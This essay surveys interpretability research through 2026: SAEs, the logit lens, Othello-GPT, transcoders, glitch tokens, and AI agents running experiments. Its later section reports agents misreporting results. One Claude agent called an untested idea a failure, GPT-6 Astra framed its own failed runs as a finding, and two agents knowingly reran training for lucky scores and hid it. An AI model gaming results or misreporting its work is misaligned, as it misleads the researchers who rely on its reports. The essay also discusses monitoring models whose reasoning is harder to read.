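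Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a similar test on neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choosing them by their descriptions and their effects on the output, without labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, a better result than SAEs got in *AxBench*, although the two studies used different tests. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

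So neurons appear to have the same weakness as SAEs when someone knows the target and has labels. Their advantage is that nobody has to train a dictionary or wonder whether it has left something out. inneratom-ai's finding that larger models need more neurons per token is still a problem for anyone who wants a complete explanation.

Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's long-term agenda was to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. On December 3 he announced that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

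Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, which often depends on knowing what the model was considering when it acted.

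Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but methods that turn activations into text work well enough that Anthropic bases some of the monitors it uses on them. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. They avoid two limitations of SAEs, the fixed dictionary and the need to interpret each latent, but their text can include invented details, which SAEs don't produce.

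### What the open tools changed

The argument that open tools prolonged a weak research direction rests mainly on what happened in 2024. Bloom's SAEs were public by that February, and a student could have compared them with linear probes on GPT-2 Small in a few days. *AxBench* appeared eleven months later, and lack of access can't explain the delay. Researchers were mostly competing on reconstruction and sparsity, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

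Neuronpedia may have contributed to this, because a latent's page shows its best examples and a plausible label, which can easily impress readers, but not how well a probe would detect the same concept. The site also made it quick to publish another observation about a latent, while collecting labeled data for a fair comparison remained slow.

AI companies would almost certainly have built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without open tools, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest SAEs were for models that outsiders couldn't examine. If Google DeepMind had also kept its SAEs private, the evidence about whether SAEs were useful would have come from the companies that made them. Gemma Scope let a university team run *AxBench* within about six months of Gemma Scope's release, using Neuronpedia's labels as the list of concepts. Because the benchmark was open too, Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge the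 result on the same test and publish their code.

The open tools probably shortened the time researchers spent overestimating SAEs, though researchers could have used the tools to find the problem almost a year sooner. SAEs justified only part of the attention they received. They are still a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar model, but they haven't become the general-purpose detectors and controls that many people expected in 2023.

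Researchers seem to have learned to compare methods with baselines earlier. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained classifiers about a month after Cammarata's essay, whereas *AxBench* compared SAEs with baselines fifteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

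## Which findings by volunteers and independent researchers have lasted?

A finding can reasonably count as lasting if others have reproduced it, researchers were still using or building on it in 2025 and 2026, and no better explanation has replaced it. Five results from outside the companies' own research plans have enough of a record to judge. They are among the community's best-known results, so we can't infer from them what share of the community's work lasts.

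| Finding | First public | Who did it, and their position |
|---|---|---|
| The logit lens | 2020 | nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger with no stated funding |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, in the MATS mentoring program |
| The linear board in Othello-GPT | March 2023 | Neel Nanda, as a personal project, and later Andrew Lee (University of Michigan) and Martin Wattenberg (Harvard) |
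| Sparse autoencoders on Pythia models | September 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham in MATS, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben on grants, Aidan Ewart at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research |
| Transcoders | June 2024 | Jacob Dunefsky (Yale) and Philippe Chlenski (Columbia), both on grants, with Nanda |

Only the logit lens and the first version of the Othello result appear to have been unpaid, and Nanda was already a professional researcher when he did the Othello work. Most of the people behind the other three findings had grants, stipends or salaries. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for part of the work on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and also supported Neuronpedia.

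### The logit lens

The logit lens takes a few lines of code and no training, and it has become a standard first step in examining a model. Bau Lab's teaching material describes it as the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model and credits an anonymous blog post. At least eight forum posts from the first seven months of 2026 link to that post, *interpreting GPT*.

The conclusions in that post needed correcting sooner. nostalgebraist first argued that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after one layer the readout was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token. This closeness was measured with KL divergence, whose value depends on which of the two distributions one starts from. Two readers suggested also starting from the input. Measured that way, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and the rare word "plasma" still ranked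 high in many later layers. nostalgebraist added the new graphs to the post.

A bigger problem was that the method worked much better on GPT-2 than on some other models. nostalgebraist had trouble with the GPT-Neo models in 2021, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) examined the failures systematically. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favored some tokens over others regardless of the text. This bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers, so the lens gave the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability overall, on (geometric) average.

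Belrose and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofits EleutherAI and FAR AI and at three universities, fixed much of this by translating each layer before reading it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$ for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicted text better than the logit lens on every family of models tested, with up to 20 billion parameters. The directions that mattered most to the readout also tended to matter to the model's own output.

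The tuned lens hasn't replaced the logit lens, probably because it needs training. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or about 66 million tokens per model, while anyone can run the logit lens on a new model the day it comes out. The Jacobian lens of 2026 has nearly the same form as the tuned lens, but uses an average derivative in place of the trained matrix. So the logit lens passes the first two tests easily and the third only in part. Researchers still use it, but they have better ways of reading many models and no longer have good reason to take each layer's readout as what the model "believes" at that point.

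### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips all of them, so one move can change squares far away. Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and others trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of legal moves, with no description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a non-linear probe trained on the model's activations could recover the position of the discs, but that linear probes did poorly.

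This was a potential problem for much of interpretability, because steering, sparse autoencoders and linear probes all depend on models representing features as directions. If Othello-GPT represented its board in some other way, language models might do the same with the features researchers most want to find.

Nanda found that the original probes had been looking for the wrong property. While patching activations, he noticed neurons that were active on every other move, and this suggested that the model doesn't keep track of black and white discs. It keeps track of which discs belong to the player about to move. Let $s$ be 1 for that player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The color of a disc is then

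$$c = s\,t$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A black disc therefore has $s = 1$ on Black's turns and $s = -1$ on White's. A linear probe can read $s$ but cannot multiply it by $t$, so it cannot recover the color reliably. A probe with a hidden layer can, which explains why the non-linear probes had worked.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared two ways of labelling board squares when probing a model trained on Othello games. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached about 75% accuracy and non-linear probes reached up to 98.7%. Linear probes reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe on an untrained network reached about 35%, so the probes weren't working out the board by themselves.

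They also showed that the model uses these directions. Adding the "mine" direction for one square to the residual stream made the model treat that disc as the current player's. Across 1,000 test cases in which they flipped a disc, the model averaged 0.10 errors in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The earlier method, which adjusted the activations repeatedly until the non-linear probe produced the desired output, averaged 0.12, so a single addition worked just as well.

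From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which should not happen if the model always works out the board first. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut. Editing its internal board still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

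Nanda got the core result in about 20 hours. AXRP (2023), an AI safety research podcast, had introduced him that February as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. Lee ran all the experiments in the paper and discovered the late-game exception. Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, helped correct its conclusion.

Others soon replicated the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost identical accuracies and found the same representation even in a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used the linear board representation to study what individual neurons do. This result is the only one of the five findings that clearly passes all three tests as a claim about how a model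 works. But the model plays a board game, so the result makes linear features in language models more plausible without showing how common they are.

### Sparse autoencoders, 19 days before Anthropic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU. Cunningham's team posted the paper on September 15, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their own SAE paper on October 4.

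Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the latents made sense using OpenAI's method of scoring automatic explanations. The score is the correlation between a latent's real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE latents scored clearly higher than random directions and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

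The individual scores were modest too. The first five latents of one SAE scored between −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", and 0.57. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the correct next token got 37.5% less probability on geometric average. They reported all of this as a limitation.

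Their experiment on the task with two names was more encouraging. They patched the latents of Pythia-410M one after another to make its predictions match those for a sentence with a different indirect object. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components. This was early evidence that SAE latents could help researchers find the parts of a computation that matter, in addition to providing readable lists of examples.

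The method clearly passes the first two tests. Anthropic got similar results on another model within weeks, and people have since trained SAEs on dozens of open models. Papers such as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cite the 2023 paper and study SAEs.

The larger claim has not held up as well. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that superposition could be resolved with a scalable method that needs no labels. Korznikov and colleagues' tests with partly random SAEs have since made high interpretability scores look like weaker evidence than they did then. Cammarata, in an essay on neurons, also disputes how much superposition there is. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that listing all of a model's features would one day make it possible to guarantee that the model would not behave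 dangerously, but nobody is close to such a list.

### Transcoders

Circuits are hard to trace through MLP layers using SAEs. An SAE can describe the activations before and after an MLP layer, but thousands of neurons lie in between, and the strength of the connection between two latents varies between prompts. A patching experiment might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

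Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ on the same token is then

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is the direction that it writes, and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.3, an activation of 2 contributes 0.6, and the 0.3 stays the same for every text the model will ever process.

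They tested whether this was enough to understand a latent without looking at the texts that activate it. Starting from one latent in GPT-2 Small, they followed the strongest connections back and found latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the latent detects semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at its top examples, these included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Guessing first guards against wishful thinking much better than reading the examples and then finding a circuit to match.

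The comparison with SAEs was weaker evidence. A rater who didn't know which latents were which found 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. The team had also chosen the learning rate by testing only transcoders, and acknowledged in the paper that this may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

On the greater-than task, a few transcoder latents described one of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers better than the same number of neurons. But adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

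Anthropic's attribution graphs build directly on this work. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic for building their graphs is "essentially the same" as Dunefsky's, extended to transcoders that write to several layers. Five organizations then repeated circuit tracing on open-weight models in 2025, and Neuronpedia still offers the graphs. Transcoders therefore pass the first two tests, but the third is unresolved because Arora and colleagues trace circuits through neurons without transcoders. If their method works as well on larger models, transcoders may prove to have been a useful intermediate step.

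### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, a user who asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" would likely get the word "distribute" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. Some made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which it should always choose the most likely token.

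Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens while working on something else. They were sorting the vectors for GPT-2's and GPT-J's 50,257 tokens into clusters, and the same odd fragments kept turning up nearest to the cluster centers. These fragments also lay closest to the average of all the vectors. After finding the tokens in these open-weight models, the pair tested them on models they could reach only through OpenAI's website.

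The post drew an unusual amount of attention, and LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page shows it with 679 points and 206 comments. Nine days after it appeared, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed. Others had already noticed the best-known token, " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from three days before the post, one user called it a favorite, and another was using such tokens to tell OpenAI's models apart. Rumbelow and Watkins added a large set of these tokens and a way of finding more.

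The accepted explanation, given in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), is that the behavior comes from tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but almost or entirely missing from its training text. OpenAI fixed the vocabulary before it trained the model, so a username that was common in one collection of text could get its own token and then hardly appear in the training text. Land and Bartolo also developed automatic ways to detect such tokens in many models, which developers can use to check their models.

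More exotic research on the tokens faded. Watkins wrote at length about GPT-3's responses to " petertodd", another glitch token, and the title of a January 2024 post refers to "the final days of open GPT-3 research". OpenAI was withdrawing the old models, so nobody could continue or repeat the experiments. Glitch tokens pass the first test and have a good explanation, but there is less evidence of continued use than for the other four findings, since the strongest follow-up dates from 2024.

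### Would the laboratories have found these things anyway?

Other researchers would almost certainly have reached the SAE results without Cunningham's paper, because Anthropic's researchers must have been well into their own project when it appeared. Anthropic's paper also had more influence. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Anthropic's results inspired the flurry of research on SAEs that followed.

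Anthropic would probably have developed transcoders too. Adly Templeton and others there had already proposed the idea as "predicting future activations", and another team had called it "MLP stretchers", but neither had explored it in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the conversation that led them to try it. Nine months after their paper, Batson was the corresponding author on Anthropic's circuit tracing paper. By then, Anthropic could build on a version that two grant-funded researchers had tested.

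Before the Othello result, Chris Olah had predicted, in a discussion with Wattenberg, that there was a linear representation underneath the non-linear one. Somebody would probably have checked this eventually, but a toy model of a board game isn't an obvious priority for a company.

The logit lens is the strongest candidate for a finding that the laboratories had missed. It required only a public model and a matrix multiplication, and nostalgebraist had not seen anyone else describe it. OpenAI's researchers, who had worked with GPT-2 for longer than anybody, may have known about the effect and thought it too minor to publish, but outsiders would not have benefited from an unpublished finding.

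Volunteers and independent researchers probably brought most of these findings forward by months rather than years. They also made the findings easier to check. Cunningham's, Dunefsky's and Nanda's teams all published their code and used models that anyone can download, so later researchers could test the claims and, in several cases, correct them.

Laboratory researchers also deserve part of the credit. Nanda is an author of two of the five findings. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's scoring method and free model credits, and they thank members of the team that invented the method for discussions. Before the 2023 paper, Sharkey had published a post on SAEs with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which Cunningham and colleagues say motivated their work. On the Othello paper, the senior researcher had the first insight over a weekend and the university researcher ran the experiments, a partial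 reversal of the usual roles.

nostalgebraist, on the other hand, seems to have had no mentor, only readers who pointed out a flaw. "Independent" therefore describes these projects best if it means that no employer chose the question. It is misleading if it suggests that the researchers worked without experienced help.

### Old methods under new names

Another objection is that much of this work wasn't new. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that two communities have studied the internals of language models, and that the younger one often repeated what the older one knew. The older community, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), was publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. These researchers trained probes, studied attention patterns, linked single neurons to concepts and tested their findings by intervening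 on the model.

In 2020, most interpretability research was about images, and the usual method was to highlight the pixels that influenced a model's answer. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year to name a quite different approach, the study of circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this approach was new and important within computer vision. When circuits researchers and their followers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and methods, and they mostly did not engage with it.

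The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They could easily mistake the older community's absence from the forums for a lack of interest, while many NLP researchers did not know the forums had anything to offer them. Complaints began once mechanistic papers reached academic conferences, and Jacob Andreas of MIT joked on Twitter about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

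Activation patching is an example of misplaced credit. In a widely read 2022 guide, Nanda attributed it to a paper published that year, although two other teams had used the technique in 2020. Many tutorials made the omission worse by covering only literature from 2021 or 2022 onward, so newcomers had no reason to look for earlier work.

Among the five findings, this criticism is fair about the work on SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers on sparse representations, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at most one of them, although they do cite vision research from the 1990s and a 2021 project that had applied a similar method to a transformer. These omissions don't make the experiments on Pythia any less useful. The Othello paper, by contrast, cites work from 2013 on linear structure in word vectors and discusses earlier criticism of probes.

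Besides causing hurt feelings, the separation slowed research. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and they had developed controls for this. SAE researchers relearned much the same lesson from tests on untrained transformers in 2025 and partly random SAEs in 2026. If more of them had known the older literature, they might have run those controls in 2023.

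Mechanistic interpretability researchers have accepted some of the criticism. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that his community had begun publishing in academic venues but not in the older community's specialized tracks and workshops. One deterrent was a restriction on preprints at the main NLP conferences, which the organizers have since dropped. The Othello paper appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2023, and the circuit-tracer paper did in 2025.

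In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, but he did not claim a strict technical boundary. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote this as evidence that the label describes a social group. That seems right, but a social group can still do something new. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the study of induction heads with going beyond earlier work because it explained how two attention heads cooperate, while previous papers had described heads individually. They also credit the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity, and say that NLP researchers now use the label partly because it attracts students and funders.

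### Findings, tools and teaching

Methods have lasted better than claims about models. People still use the logit lens, although GPT-2 does not discard its input as abruptly as nostalgebraist first thought. They also still train sparse autoencoders, although few now expect a complete list of features. Work on refusal has followed the same pattern, and researchers still look for a single controlling direction.

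Shared software has probably contributed more than any one of these findings, because many of them depended on it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used TransformerLens for Othello-GPT. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joseph Bloom for advice on using and extending SAELens. Without such libraries, the same people might well have had the same ideas, but they would have taken much longer to test them, and others would have found the work harder to repeat.

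Software also needs constant work to stay useful, as the history of TransformerLens shows. The logit lens, a simple method, has needed no maintainer because anybody can rewrite it from a description in a few minutes. The two kinds of contribution are still hard to rank, since a library helps more people as long as somebody maintains it.

Teaching material goes out of date fastest. Nanda stopped recommending the 2022 problem list after less than 19 months. The large laboratories now also help to teach newcomers. For example, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire present a two-part video introduction to attribution graphs on Neuronpedia.

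What people learned from the older material can outlast it, though this is hard to measure. Anthropic's circuit tracing paper lists Hoagy Cunningham and ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, as authors. It appeared less than two years after Cunningham's SAE paper from MATS, and both researchers had already done well-known work in the open community. Their careers don't show that the community's courses and mentoring made the difference, since able people might have entered the field another way, but Anthropic's team clearly gained from researchers whose earlier work anyone could read.

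## What is left for volunteers when AI agents can run the experiments?

Steering a language model used to take a small coding project, but InterpKit, a free program by Davide Zani that Lin and colleagues featured in April 2026, does it with one command. The user names a model, gives a prompt such as "My favorite animal is the", and supplies two words, such as "aquatic" and "earth". The program turns the words into a steering direction and prints the model's answer with and without it. For experiments without a ready-made command, people can ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own. Lin and colleagues estimate that this often costs only a few dollars.

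Library developers now expect some of their users to be agents. Lin wants people to be able to name interp-engine in a prompt and have their agent use it correctly. The library comes with extensive documentation in Markdown, which language models read easily, and a chatbot that answers questions. For TransformerLens, Larson is building the tool that has Claude draft adapters. A contributor will only need to supply the new architecture's HuggingFace name, and Larson hopes that adapters might eventually need no human author.

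### An overnight run on sparse autoencoders

In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), David Chanin describes giving a Claude Opus 4.6 agent the more open-ended job of improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset whose true features are known.

A text file held the goal and a list of ideas, and a small program repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the file. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes added ideas to the file or removed them.

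By morning Claude had raised the F1 score for detecting the true features from the previous best of 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, matching a classifier trained on the right answers. The average cosine similarity between the latents' directions and those of the true features also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that an SAE of this size can't raise that similarity much above 0.87, so Claude achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

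Claude's best idea came from a 2010 paper on a method called LISTA, which Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary SAE computes its latents in one step. Claude's version also reconstructs the activations from those latents and passes the error through the encoder. It then uses the result, weighted by 0.3, to correct the latents. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well.

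Chanin had told Claude to look at related fields, but Claude found the paper on its own. It also adapted a training loss from a paper on rare concepts, which gave a small improvement. Many of its other ideas were less original, and two were settings that already existed in Chanin's code. A commenter added that SAE researchers already knew about these older algorithms in 2024.

Claude was too confident about its results. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin asked it to check whether the code was running. It also kept building on its first successes until Chanin pushed it to try something different.

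It isn't clear that the improvements help on real language models. The LISTA encoder seems to break on them at the setting that worked best on artificial data, and Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise at gentler settings. Testing one change properly can cost over $1,000 in computing, which is a lot for an independent researcher to spend on an uncertain idea.

The same commenter warned that agents can mistake luck for progress because they try so many things. Suppose an agent spends a day on one GPU training 72 equally good SAEs, at 20 minutes each, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best one will score about 0.024 above the average, and an agent that keeps it will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Chanin's gain of 0.09 is probably too big to explain this way, but some of the small steps toward it may be luck. Chanin also suspected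 that Claude had fitted its changes too closely to this one dataset, and planned to try them on others.

Another reader had run the same kind of experiment two weeks earlier, using a team of Claude agents. They reached 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any latent whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. This method was also untested on real models. Claude wrote the whole research report. Neither person seems to have known about the other's project.

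### How good are agents at research?

Chanin's example is a single case, on a problem with a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured more systematically how well models choose experiments once somebody else has chosen the problem. On eight machine-learning tasks, models and human experts described experiments in words, and the same AI coder ran them all, so programming skill didn't count. A model that reached a score in 10 GPU-hours when an expert needed 20 would count as twice as efficient.

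Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so repeating Chanin's experiment today would probably produce better results.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the human experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

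None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive. Most of the experts' work combined known methods, and 8% modified one.

A test with the scoring rule hidden is more relevant to interpretability, where researchers seldom have a score that shows whether they are right. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half on four such tasks. The sample was too small to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the tasks with the rule hidden, so they might have struggled as well.

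In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do at work. No model met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on response length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Like Claude's bug, this mistake would be easy to miss for anyone who read only the report.

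Agents sometimes knowingly inflate their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. After adjusting for training time, the better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out.

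### The community's rules for AI help

Neuronpedia's team uses AI for coding and many other tasks, including much of the work on interp-engine, but is stricter about its use in writing and outside contributions. Since May 2026, the team's posts have opened with a statement that a person wrote them and that AI neither generated nor edited the text. Lin said this had always been true, but that it is better to be explicit at this stage of AI development. The team also dropped the AI-generated podcast that accompanied each post, partly because people were confused about what it was.

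Contributors may use AI "as a copilot, not the director". The team can't easily enforce this, because a finished notebook doesn't show who made the decisions. Goldfine's replication harness, which Neuronpedia recommended a month earlier, instead leaves nearly all the work to an agent. That seems reasonable for a replication, where the paper supplies the question and the harness sets the format. It would work much less well for a new benchmark, where most of the value lies in the decisions.

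### Which jobs still need people?

The usual answer is that volunteers can choose the questions, and there is decent evidence for it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

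Two studies in other fields support the same conclusion. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI research proposals with what researchers later published. The proposals matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This measure penalizes good ideas that nobody else has had, so the study is less convincing than the other two.

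All three studies compare models with established researchers, so they are less reassuring for newcomers. A beginner may be no better than Fable 5 at choosing between proposals. Choosing questions may therefore remain a job for humans, but not for most volunteers.

People from other fields may have more to offer at the start. Lin and colleagues think agents are especially unlikely to try something like Michael Kenney's use of systems biology on attribution graphs. Jaffe and Sherburn also saw no surprising borrowing between fields in the strongest submissions. But Claude borrowed LISTA from classical signal processing, a field Chanin doesn't know well. Signal processing is close to SAE research and systems biology is much further away, so outsiders' advantage probably lies in distant fields. It could disappear quickly, since it is easy to tell an agent to read more widely.

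Of the work left for volunteers, checking results has the strongest evidence behind it. Chanin caught an agent drawing a conclusion its experiment didn't support, as did Hong and colleagues, and Owen and Bye. Beginners like the one who tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 can do some checks, such as looking at whether the code ran or repeating a result with new seeds. Other checks need money more than skill, as Chanin's $1,000 estimate shows, and volunteers have little money.

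Agents can do some of this work. After each run in *TasteVal*, an AI auditor read the logs and flagged possible cheating, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed every flag by hand. This saves people a lot of reading, but they won't catch any cheating that the auditor misses. Letting models judge overall quality by themselves also seems unwise, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

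Upkeep is harder to assess. Writing an adapter is almost ideal work for an agent because TransformerLens' test suite can check the result. But more drafts mean more work for reviewers, and the library has been short of them before. Other decisions can't be checked by a test. For example, version 3.0 removed several loading options, and Larson asked the people who had relied on them to describe what they needed before deciding on a replacement. An agent could write the replacement, but someone has to choose between users who want different things and take responsibility for the choice.

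### Learning to research when the agent can do the project

If a newcomer's first projects are mainly practice, as Nanda says, a newcomer who has an agent finish one in an afternoon misses the most useful part. Chanin knew from long experience with SAEs that something was wrong with Claude's failed round. A newcomer who had only read agents' reports might have accepted its conclusion. Nobody seems to have measured how well people learn research by reading such reports.

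Agents can also teach. Chanin learned about LISTA from Claude. Having Claude run the experiments also solved a concentration problem, because Chanin got distracted while waiting an hour for each result. A sensible compromise for a newcomer is to do the first few experiments by hand, then write down a prediction before the agent runs each later one. If the result is far from the prediction, the newcomer has to find out whether the code, the agent or their own understanding was wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Opus 5.0 often began making its own numerical predictions when they forced it to think longer between experiments.

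Agents save far more time for the people who produce results than for those who review them. A volunteer with one GPU could generate several reports overnight, while a careful reader might need an hour for each. arXiv has already limited submissions, but a forum or a software repository can't easily do the same without discouraging the newcomers it hopes to attract. It would help if authors had to do the first check themselves, by rerunning their best result with new seeds on data the agent hadn't used, before asking anyone to read about it.

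### A bigger community or a smaller one?

The optimistic view is that volunteers used to lack engineering time more than ideas. Someone who knows systems biology but little about GPUs can now test an idea in a weekend, and better models let them do more in each hour. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people sped up a model-training script. Those working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much the people contributed.

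The pessimistic view is that the same tools help well-funded teams more, because they can run hundreds of agents and pay to verify the results. Volunteers would be left checking other people's work, which earns little credit. Beginners would lose small projects as a way to show mentors what they can do, since a mentor can no longer assume that whoever submits a polished notebook understands it.

The optimistic view seems right for now for people who already know how to spot a bad experiment, but doubtful for beginners, unless courses and mentors can teach judgment without relying on the finished project. The division of work could shift quickly wherever there is a clear test of success. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Work on model adapters could be automated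 next.
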